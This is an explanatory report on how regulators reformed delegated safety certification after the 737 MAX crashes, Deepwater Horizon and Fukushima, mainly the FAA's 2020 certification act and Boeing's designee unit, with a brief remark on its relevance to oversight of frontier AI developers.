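# Reforms after delegated certification failures and whether they restored independent oversight

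## What had failed before each reform, and how can restored independence be recognised?

Safety regulators in many industries rely on the companies they oversee to do part of the checking. Disasters in three industries led governments to reform regulators that had relied on those companies too heavily. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the US Department of the Interior broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling. After the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, the US Congress passed a law changing how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

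Politicians presented each reform as a return to independent oversight. All three came under strain in 2026, when the US government moved to reunite the offshore bureaus, Boeing regained authority to issue certificates for individual aircraft, and years of falsified earthquake data came to light in Japan. This record is also relevant to governments now deciding who should check frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can still decide before a comparable disaster.

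### Why a regulator lets a company check itself

In delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. Aviation has the most developed version. Before a US manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the FAA must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A type certificate depends on many smaller findings, each a judgement that a part, system or test result meets a particular rule. Congress allows the FAA to delegate these findings to qualified private people. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a company such as Boeing does certification work for the agency through employees called ODA unit members, who remain on the company's payroll.

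The FAA first decides which tasks to keep and which to delegate. The company must then show through analysis, inspections and tests that its design complies with the rules. For a delegated task, a unit member examines this evidence and decides whether the design complies. The FAA reviews the unit's work, in principle looking hardest where the risk is greatest, and issues the type certificate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, the FAA intended to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new. The split can change during a project, and it changed a great deal on the 737 MAX.

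Regulators delegate because manufacturers' engineers know the product better than any outsider and would be expensive to replace. Some form of delegation has existed in US aviation since the 1920s (*Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*), and Congress has repeatedly expanded it since creating the FAA in 1958. Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head at the time of the second crash, estimated at a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2019 that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and about $1.8 billion to do the work without delegation (*Senate Hearing 116-353*). He added that the European Union's aviation regulator delegates much more than the FAA does. Elwell was defending the programme, and his estimate was for abolishing it entirely, so it gives little indication of what it would cost to keep more of the critical findings inside the agency. Still, no regulator could hire on that scale quickly,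 and the practical argument has always been about how much to delegate and under what supervision.

The form of the delegation matters as well as the amount. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who dealt regularly with a named FAA contact. The ODA programme, which the FAA established in 2005 and fully implemented by 2009, moved the appointment to the company. Boeing chose and managed its own unit of about 1,500 people, and Boeing managers stood between the unit members and the FAA's specialists. This spared the agency individual queries, but it also reduced the conversations in which an engineer might have mentioned a doubt. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they failed to decide as the FAA would, and that this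 check had gone.

Auditors and unions warned about the FAA's oversight before it certified the 737 MAX. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the Department of Transportation, including the FAA, found in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) that the FAA could not adequately determine how many people it needed to supervise the programme. Its staffing model left out obvious influences on workload, such as a company's size and the complexity of its projects. Oversight was thinnest at companies that supply components to other manufacturers. Calvin Scovel, then the inspector general, told the U.S. Senate that the FAA had overseen only 4% of the people doing certification work on its behalf at these companies during the period his auditors reviewed. In February 2017, a month before the 737 MAX received its type certificate, three unions representing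 FAA staff objected in writing to a plan to move engineers from early review to later audits. They argued that it went against human nature to assume that a profit-making company under heavy financial pressure would always make the right finding.

### The three failures

The 737 MAX carried new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, a faulty reading triggered it again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. Boeing designed the system, and its employees also checked it during much of the certification. The House Committee on Transportation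 and Infrastructure reported that the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and that 79 of 91 were delegated by November 2016. MCAS was among the items the FAA first kept and later delegated. The FAA office supervising Boeing's 1,500 unit members had between 42 and 45 staff, including about two dozen engineers. A review panel of international aviation authorities reported that only six of those engineers were senior.

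Oversight of offshore drilling failed in a different way. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from the wells and regulated their safety. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people, and about 170 million gallons of oil escaped over almost three months, according to an estimate given in *Senate Hearing 112-1*. President Obama's commission of inquiry traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, according to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. The commission found a weak regulator behind those mistakes. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes its finding that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. The commission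 also found that the agency lacked the resources and technical expertise to supervise the work. Its funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, the Arctic Research Consortium of the United States. Much of the expertise was in the industry. The American Petroleum Institute lobbied for more drilling and also ran the committees that wrote technical safety standards. The commission criticised this double role, as the progressive news site ThinkProgress reported.

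Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for promoting nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the evacuation contributed to many deaths, particularly among the old and the ill. TEPCO staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, while the plant was prepared for less than 6 metres. The company gave the agency that result four days before the tsunami. In 2012, a Japanese parliamentary commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded that the accident was man-made and that the regulators had let the operator's interests determine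 the pace of safety improvements.

Only the aviation case involved delegation in the strict sense. Neither the MMS nor the Japanese agency formally appointed company employees to make its findings. Their failures came from a conflict of mandate, where the same organisation or ministry had to both promote and restrain an activity, combined with dependence on the operator's expertise and data. This difference affects what a reform can achieve. Splitting an agency in two may resolve a conflict of mandate, but it would not have changed the fact that Boeing paid the members of its unit. A regulator that makes every finding itself may still rely on data that only the company can produce.

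### Capture, and two meanings of independence

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees more than the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people had since become too quick to diagnose it. By the book's demanding standard, anyone alleging capture should be able to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it. A regulator may also fail without being captured, because it has too few engineers or because elected politicians put oil production ahead of inspections.

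The FAA's failure involved some regulatory capture and a good deal of incapacity. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed capture. Its best evidence is that senior FAA managers overrode the agency's own technical experts in Boeing's favour, once over the protection of rudder cables on the 737 MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey finished in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure, including from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the agency's aviation safety staff answered, so discontented staff may be over-represented. However, the FAA official Burleson (2019) told senators that certifying the 737 MAX had taken five years and 110,000 hours of work by the agency's engineers and test pilots. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in a 2021 audit that Boeing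 and the FAA had followed the established process. It blamed the failure on poor guidance, gaps in communication and an FAA that did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The 110,000 hours are therefore weaker evidence of sound oversight than they appear, because staff can work that long without examining the most important risks.

Politics is a serious alternative to capture as an explanation for the MMS's failure. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes a long shift in political and public opinion away from safe drilling and towards oil and gas production. The spill interrupted this shift only briefly, and attention had returned to energy costs before engineers capped the well. If Carrigan is right, the agency was largely doing what elected officials and voters wanted, and making it more independent of oil companies would not have changed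 that. Kurokawa's commission was more certain about Japan, calling the relationship between the regulators and TEPCO a typical example of capture. It stressed that the company had used its greater technical knowledge to delay or weaken new requirements.

Independence, the supposed remedy, has two meanings. Formal independence means legal protections such as fixed terms, a separate budget and freedom from ministerial orders. In the early 2000s, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built a widely used index of it, scoring regulators from 0 to 1 on the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and the extent of its regulatory powers. The index makes agencies comparable across countries, and anyone with the statutes can check a score. However, it mostly measures independence from politicians,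 so a regulator could score close to 1 and still depend on a manufacturer for all its data.

A regulator is independent in practice when it has shown that it will decide against the wishes of industry and government. Martino Maggetti compared European regulators in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. He did not study aircraft or reactor inspectorates, and his method relied partly on the judgement of people close to the agencies, so the finding may not hold for such inspectorates. It is still reason enough not to accept a new statute as proof that a reform has worked.

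### Five tests

Five tests can distinguish a reform that restored independent oversight from one that changed only appearances. The tests of mandate, personnel and durability can largely be assessed from statutes, budgets and organisation charts, often from the first day. Those of evidence and refusal depend mainly on conduct, which may take years to judge.

A regulator passes the *mandate* test if the body that decides on safety neither promotes the activity nor earns money from it. The MMS failed because one agency of roughly 1,600 people, by Carrigan's count, regulated offshore production, leased the seabed and collected the revenue. The Interior Department accepted this diagnosis and, in *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, gave its aim as separating resource management from safety oversight. The FAA is a less clear case. It earned nothing from the sale of a 737, and Congress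 no longer charged it with promoting air travel, but the aviation lawyer Ronnie Gipson described its process for approving changes to existing designs as a remnant of the days when Congress did.

The *personnel* test is who hires, pays and can punish the people who check. Boeing did all three for its unit members. In the company's November 2016 survey, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These perceptions do not prove that anyone signed a false finding, but they come from inside the company at the height of the 737 MAX work, and they reached Congress only through a whistleblower. The FAA could withdraw a designee's authority but seldom did, and in one case under the older system it took more than three years. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG was still reporting that the structure of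 Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. Civil-service pay does not guarantee independence either, since FAA managers also overruled their own employees.

A regulator passes the *evidence* test if it can produce or verify the facts for itself. Boeing learned early in the programme that one of its test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a condition the pilot judged "catastrophic". Several unit members knew of the result, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016 another unit member questioned whether the system's repeated activation would hamper pilots. Boeing reviewed the point, decided that it broke no real requirement, made minor adjustments and did not tell the FAA about the concern. A duty to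 disclose would have helped in both cases, but the FAA would still have depended on what Boeing chose to test. The stronger form of the test is therefore whether a regulator can run the simulation, inspect the raw data or commission someone else to do so.

A regulator passes the *refusal* test if it has stopped something costly. Scovel told the U.S. Senate that the FAA was the last safety regulator to ground the 737 MAX after the Ethiopian crash. Elwell replied that other countries had acted without data, and that the FAA acted once refined satellite tracking showed the two flights behaving alike. His argument has some force, since a regulator that acts for a stated reason also knows what would have to change before it lifts the ban. But his argument put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop flights, even though two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. The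 FAA had also accommodated Boeing before the crashes, when the company sought an exception from the rule requiring an alerting system that helps pilots rank simultaneous warnings, which modern airliners carry. Boeing argued that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA agreed.

A regulator's refusals are an uncertain guide to its independence. A regulator that refuses few applications may be timid, or it may be so credible that companies withdraw weak applications before they are rejected. A single celebrated refusal may also be a gesture. Refusals are useful evidence when they seriously harmed the company, the government would have preferred approval, and the decision stood.

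*Durability*, finally, is how hard the reform is to undo. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar abolished the MMS on June 18, 2010, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, less than two months after the well blew out and before any commission had reported. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026) records that on April 3, 2026 the department announced plans to unify the two bureaus that had taken over leasing and safety. A later secretary can often reverse a reform made by order, whereas changing a statute needs a majority in the legislature. Even a statute offers limited protection, because legislators can leave it unchanged but hold the regulator's budget flat while the industry grows, which is how the MMS became unable to keep up with deepwater drilling.

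## What did the 2020 aircraft certification act change in who checks a design?

Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020 as part of a larger spending bill. The Act let the FAA reject new members of the company units that check designs on its behalf, though the people in those units still work for the manufacturer. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety information that Boeing had been able to withhold.

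### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer with an entirely new aircraft applies to the FAA for a type certificate. For a new version of an existing aircraft, it usually asks the FAA to amend the old certificate, which takes less work because the agency does not re-examine the whole design. The FAA first certified the 737 in December 1967 and had amended its certificate a dozen times by 2021, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report.

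The FAA then decides which rules apply. An amended design must generally meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies, but the agency can waive one if the manufacturer shows an equivalent level of safety. If a feature is so new that no suitable rule exists, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

The agency then divides the findings between its own engineers and the company's ODA unit, within the limits of a procedures manual it approves for each company. The tests behind those findings can be extensive. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours for the largest MAX model, with tests ranging from braking on wet runways to a new engine anti-ice system.

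While unit members and FAA specialists make their findings, a separate FAA branch decides what training pilots will need. After the FAA issues the type certificate, the manufacturer must obtain a production certificate, which confirms that its factories can reliably reproduce the design, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The FAA can also delegate work at these later stages.

Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and it can reopen and reverse a delegate's decision on its own initiative. But by Elias's count, its certification service had about 1,350 staff in 2021 to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers. With so few staff, the agency will reverse a bad finding only if something brings the finding to its attention.

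### The instruction to "delegate fully"

Congress pushed delegation furthest in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which became law on October 5 of that year, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The law's text, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's procedures manual. The FAA could limit a function only if an inspection or investigation after the delegation showed that safety and the public interest required the limit. It then had to help the company return to "full authority status". The law also set up an ODA office inside the FAA. If a company asked, this office had to remove existing limits on low- and medium-risk work unless it had documented concerns about the company's performance.

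These clauses reversed the burden of proof by requiring the FAA to have evidence of a problem before it could take work back. A cautious regulator would want evidence of competence before delegating the work. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX 19 months earlier, so the clauses do not explain what went wrong with it, but they do show that Congress shared responsibility for the direction of the programme.

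Section 107 of the 2020 Act removed these 2018 provisions, so the FAA can once again keep an item without first proving that a company has performed badly. Another section repealed performance targets, also from 2018, that had pushed the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The ODA office must still lift a limit "immediately" if it reassesses the limit and finds that the company's performance meets its objectives, but it now carries out such a reassessment only when it considers one appropriate.

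### Who may check, and who may lean on them

Since January 1, 2022, a company that designs aircraft, engines or other aviation equipment has needed the FAA's approval for each new member of its ODA unit, though the company still picks the candidate. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA has 30 days to accept or reject the candidate, cannot delegate that decision to the company, and can later withdraw its approval for any reason it considers appropriate. For makers of large airliners, Congress also told the FAA to review the qualifications of existing members.

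As an exception, the FAA may let a company put candidates to work before approving them, for up to 30 days from the date of the application. The agency's deadline for a decision is also 30 days, so a candidate could make findings throughout the review. The company must first have a safety management system, meaning formal procedures for finding, assessing and controlling hazards, and must satisfy the FAA that it can ensure the integrity of these provisional decisions. If the FAA rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made. This seems a reasonable compromise, since slow approval could otherwise stall a project.

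The criteria for approval are a more serious weakness. They cover technical knowledge, past enforcement action and "good moral character", but not the candidate's position inside the company, such as whether he or she reports to a manager whose bonus depends on finishing the aircraft on time. The FAA can therefore screen out incompetent candidates more easily than those who are vulnerable to pressure from the company.

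Congress addressed unit members' vulnerability to pressure by banning interference with their work. A supervisor at a maker of large aircraft who interferes now breaks the law and faces a civil penalty. The U.S. Code defines interference to include "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member improperly. It also includes giving the member duties that conflict with the checking, which could matter a great deal for engineers who divide their time between designing and certifying. The pressure that Boeing's unit members described in the company's 2016 survey may have been subtler than either. For example, a manager who keeps mentioning the delivery date probably isn't interfering under this definition.

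Reports of interference go first to an office inside the company, which investigates and then informs the FAA. A unit member can also go directly to the FAA, because the Act forbids both the company and the agency to stop unit members and FAA staff from talking to each other. The FAA must assign its own advisers to keep in regular contact with unit members at makers of large airliners and their engines, and to monitor their work. This restores some of the direct contact that designees had under the older system. In 2024 Congress also required unit members to take ethics training, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

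The Act also addressed pressure inside the FAA. New employees must wait a year before supervising the oversight of a former employer, and the agency can no longer pay bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. The Act created a formal appeals process for disputes over whether a design complies, which both the manufacturer and FAA engineers working on the project can use. A senior official must give written reasons and disclose any private contact with the company about the appeal. If managers overrule a specialist, as they did over the 737 MAX's rudder cables, the specialist can now require them to explain the decision on the record. The final decision stays within the agency, however, and no court can review it.

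### What the FAA must see for itself

Two provisions relate directly to how MCAS, the software behind the crashes, was certified. The first limits what the FAA may delegate when a feature's failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. The agency must review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates the finding of compliance or the review of the safety assessment. For a flight-control system, the central assumption is how quickly a pilot will recognise a fault and respond.

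The 2020 act lets the FAA delegate certification of a novel feature in a critical component once the agency has validated the assumptions, according to a summary of the enacted text by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020). It also exempts anything the FAA judges to be a "routine task". Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* instead describes the law as prohibiting the FAA from delegating certification of such features. An earlier House bill would have gone further than the enacted text by forbidding the FAA to delegate a task solely because it lacked the staff or expertise to do it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on that bill, *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020). The enacted paragraph contains no such rule, so a shortage of engineers can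 still lead the FAA to delegate critical work to the company.

The second provision is a duty of disclosure, and it applies whether or not the FAA has delegated the item. The U.S. Code now directs the agency to require the following from anyone seeking or holding a type certificate for a large aircraft:

- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that controls a safety-critical function, or changes the flight path, without a command from the crew;
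- any condition that the company expects or has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling problem that would break the rules without software to correct it;
- a safety assessment of these systems, and of any other whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The company must update this information when it learns something new or changes the design significantly. A company that knowingly withholds it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is small compared with the price of an airliner, but the FAA can also refuse or revoke the certificate. Individuals have more to lose, since a pilot who knowingly makes a false statement on a company's behalf loses their airline licence. The FAA took more than three years after the Act to propose the detailed requirements, in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024).

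### Safety management, the expert panel and the budget

The Act required the FAA to make large manufacturers adopt safety management systems. Each system must include a confidential channel for employees to report hazards, and the company must send the FAA a summary of these reports at least twice a year. The FAA had begun work on such a requirement in 2014, but Elias found that it had not published a proposal by September 2021. The agency uses data from these systems to decide where to look, which makes sense when inspectors are scarce, but a company with poor reporting may get less scrutiny than it needs.

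Section 103 created a temporary panel of 24 to review companies with authority to certify large airliners, and above all Boeing. U.S. Congress fixed its membership in detail:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| FAA employees | 5 |
| NASA | 2 |
| Unions for pilots, Boeing-type assembly and design staff, and FAA engineers and inspectors | 6 |
| Airline safety staff | 4 |
| Other companies with an ODA | 4 |
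| Independent aerospace experts | 2 |
| Lawyer with ODA expertise | 1 |

The panel could vote by majority to enter a company's premises, read unredacted records and interview staff. A finding needed the support of 10 members and a recommendation needed 18, so seven members could block a recommendation. Airlines and other ODA companies together held eight seats, though they would not necessarily vote together, because airlines have their own reasons to want safe aircraft. The high threshold still favoured recommendations that most of the industry could accept. Members who disagreed could publish a dissent.

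The panel could not change anything itself. The FAA could limit, suspend or end a company's authority after reading the panel's report, but it already had that power before the act. The act added requirements that the FAA publish the report within five days, explain within six months why it rejected any recommendation, and tell Congress within a year whether it considered each company able to do its delegated work safely.

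The Act authorized $27 million a year for fiscal 2021 to 2023 to recruit and keep the engineers, inspectors and other certification experts needed for more oversight. This was about a tenth of the certification service's annual budget of roughly $260 million, and 1.5% of the $1.8 billion that Daniel Elwell had estimated it would cost to do without delegation. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress still had to provide the money separately.

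### The crew-alerting deadline

From December 27, 2022, the act barred the FAA from issuing a type certificate for a large airliner without a crew-alerting system that ranks warnings. Before the crashes, the FAA had excused the 737 MAX from having such a system. The deadline threatened Boeing's plans because two versions, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were still awaiting certification as it approached.

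Congress relented in another spending bill. AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022), from the aviation trade press, reported the compromise, which became law two days after the deadline. The amended U.S. Code exempts any application that a manufacturer submitted before December 27, 2020, which covers both aircraft. In return, Boeing must improve the alerting on the whole MAX family at its own expense. It must add another, calculated measurement of the angle at which the wing meets the air, which the faulty sensors misread in both crashes, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the change makes bad air data less likely and shortens the checklist pilots follow when a sensor fails.

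There was a reasonable safety case for the exemption. Pilots move between versions of the 737, and a different alerting system on two versions could confuse them. The original deadline also didn't apply to the MAX 8 and MAX 9 aircraft already in service, which the compromise does cover. But the new deadlines depend on Boeing's progress with the MAX 10. New aircraft must have the improvements from one year after the FAA certifies that model, and older ones from three years after. Boeing completed the MAX 10's planned certification flights only in July 2026, so airlines can fly unimproved aircraft until at least mid-2029. The episode also showed manufacturers that Congress might move a statutory safety deadline if an important aircraft was going to miss it.

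### One flight-control function under the old rules and the new

Suppose a manufacturer is developing a new version of an old airliner. Its engines make the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres, so engineers add software that uses one sensor and pushes the nose down without a command from the pilot. Midway through the project, the engineers make the software more powerful. In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and calls the result catastrophic.

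Under the old rules, the FAA would probably have checked the function itself at first because it was new, then delegated the checking once the function seemed familiar, as it did with MCAS. The agency would then have depended on the company's staff to report problems voluntarily. The Act creates seven points at which the function should come to the FAA's attention.

| Stage | Before the Act | Under the Act |
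|---|---|---|
| 1. Application | No duty to list all system changes in one place | The company lists every new or changed system it knows of in a single document |
| 2. Early design | Details may stay with the company's unit | The FAA receives the design, failure modes and safety assessment |
| 3. Choosing who checks | The FAA can delegate the function once it no longer seems new | The FAA first validates the assumed pilot response, if a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic |
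| 4. Simulator test | No specific duty to report the result | The company reports any condition it has concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic |
| 5. More powerful software | The FAA may not hear of the change | The company reports a material change, and the FAA reassesses at set milestones whether the system is novel |
| 6. Finding of compliance | A member whom the company appointed makes the finding | The FAA has approved the member or reviewed his or her qualifications, and supplies an adviser |
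| 7. Manuals and training | No specific statutory duty to describe such a system | The manual describes the function and what to do if it fails, and the FAA reviews the training proposal itself |

The second of these is the most reliable because it covers any system that moves critical controls without a pilot's command, even if the manufacturer rates the risk as low. The third is easier to avoid. It applies only if a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and the manufacturer's own engineers usually make the first assessment of that. If they assume that pilots will respond within a few seconds, they may rate the failure as less serious, and the FAA may never validate that assumption. An alert FAA engineer could catch this from the material disclosed at the second stage.

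The simulator test shows another gap in the duty, which covers conditions that the company "anticipates or has concluded" would be catastrophic. One pilot's opinion does not amount to a conclusion by the company, and Boeing could have argued that it considered the result and decided that trained pilots would respond faster. A separate duty to report new information might still apply if the result materially changed what the company had already told the FAA. The Act also requires manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilot response on evidence, but that requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues new regulations.

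A regulator can see a company's evidence without controlling how the company produces it. Before letting the 737 MAX fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests to measure how quickly pilots reacted, while the whole industry was watching the aircraft. According to Elias, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee's majority found that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one of these tests and that an FAA pilot appeared to have gone along with it.

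The certification of the MAX 7 in August 2026 gives some idea of how the FAA now works. The FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. CAPA, an aviation research firm, reported in *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) that the FAA required changes to the aircraft, including to its flight-control software and alerting system. The FAA was describing its own conduct, on an aircraft that was certain to attract attention, but the involvement it described was much closer than MCAS received.

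### What the Act left alone

The company still employs the people who check its designs. The Act wrote this into law by requiring each new unit member to be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company, or to work for one of its suppliers. The company also decides their pay and promotion, and they will probably need a job there when the project ends. The FAA nonetheless maintains that designees are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them" when they act on the agency's behalf.

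There are reasons to keep delegation besides the cost of replacing it. Engineers who work with a new flight-control system every day may notice a problem long before an outside inspector would. Delegating routine findings should also free the FAA's specialists to work on the dangerous and unfamiliar ones. The Eno Center points out that delegation is standard in aircraft certification worldwide, and that the Act was meant to strengthen the system, not replace it.

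These are good arguments for using company engineers, but they do not show that the company must control their careers. Congress could have charged manufacturers a fee to pay checkers employed by the FAA, at least for critical systems. It could also have had the FAA go back to appointing individuals who answered directly to the agency. Either reform would have cost money and slowed some projects, but the FAA would still not have had to make every finding itself. The Act instead left the engineers employed by the manufacturers and added approvals, penalties and reporting duties.

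Measured by the five tests, the Act improved evidence the most. On personnel, it gave the FAA some control over who joins and leaves the unit, but not over what happens to them while they are there. Both improvements depend on the FAA having engineers with the time and knowledge to question what a company sends them. The $27 million authorization ended with fiscal 2023. In 2025, about 1,200 employees across the FAA were expecting to leave under a government incentive programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). Inspectors were not eligible, but the service warned that the agency could lose senior leaders and technical experts.

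## Did the FAA regain control over Boeing after 2020?

The FAA regained some control over Boeing, more over its designs than over its factories. It examined the newest 737 models more closely than the original MAX and limited Boeing's production after a panel blew out of a nearly new airliner in January 2024. But that accident followed years of problems with one factory procedure, which the FAA had failed to connect in its audits. In July 2026 the agency restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, citing a trial whose results it described only in general terms.

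### The expert panel's review

The 2020 Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene the expert panel on Boeing's ODA. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late, and finished in February 2024. Its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. They held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees, from assembly workers to a board member.

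The panel had far better access to Boeing than an outside critic could get, though Boeing had some influence over that access. Every request went through two company contacts, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Confidentiality agreements kept the company's documents out of the published report, so readers cannot check how the panel interpreted them. The panel also tended to write that "some" or "many" employees held a view, without giving numbers. Its work is good evidence that certain problems existed at Boeing, but it gives little idea of how common they were.

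The panel reached 27 findings and made 53 recommendations. It expected Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, and concluded that the company's documents and employees had not provided objective evidence that this commitment was as strong as Boeing described. Many employees did not know what the safety management system was for. They doubted that the company's reporting channel was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those reports systematically. Boeing's expertise in how pilots interact with aircraft had also declined through years of reorganisation and downsizing, and the company was still rebuilding it. That expertise matters to the FAA because the agency must now validate Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

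In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its ODA unit, which had over 1,000 members, from its design engineers and business divisions. The panel found that this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used in furloughs (mandatory unpaid leave).

Boeing had not fully put the change into practice. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the former structure. The company supervisors who had authority over the engineers' pay and careers also took part in the annual audits of their work for the FAA. Some unit members told the panel that, after concerns about interference came up, their managers had treated them differently or given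 them assignments they had not requested. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the new protections worked, but Boeing supplied none.

These are predictable weaknesses in a law that punishes harassment but leaves pay and promotion to the company. The FAA has since alleged more direct pressure. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply.

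The panel also criticised the FAA, whose staff described cases in which managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either. The panel did not say how many cases there were or when they happened, but the complaint resembles the earlier dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, raised a similar concern in a letter to the head of the FAA, quoting an earlier finding that the agency's managers were often reluctant to listen to inspectors and support the enforcement they requested.

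The panel also found that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as suppliers, quality control and problems with aircraft already in service. It recommended that the FAA stop this. Unit members would then not have to inform on their employer, but the agency would lose an informal source of information about factories where it had few inspectors.

The panel calculated that product safety contributed 5 of the 116 points in the company performance score behind Boeing executives' 2022 annual bonuses, or about 4%. The calculation covers only the annual bonus. Boeing's long-term incentive scheme required executives to complete safety training, and since 2020 the company's rules have let it reclaim incentive pay over some safety violations. In January 2023, the FAA proposed a rule, ordered by Congress, that would require manufacturers to adopt a code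 of ethics making safety the highest priority. That August, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation".

The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations in its reply, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), and promised to track each one. The panel had addressed 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both.

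### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel's report came out, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug while climbing away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a fuselage panel that fills an opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. The cabin lost pressure at about 14,800 feet with 177 people aboard. Eight suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

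The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not regulate the industry. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts meant to hold the door plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug gradually moved upward during earlier flights and came free on Flight 1282.

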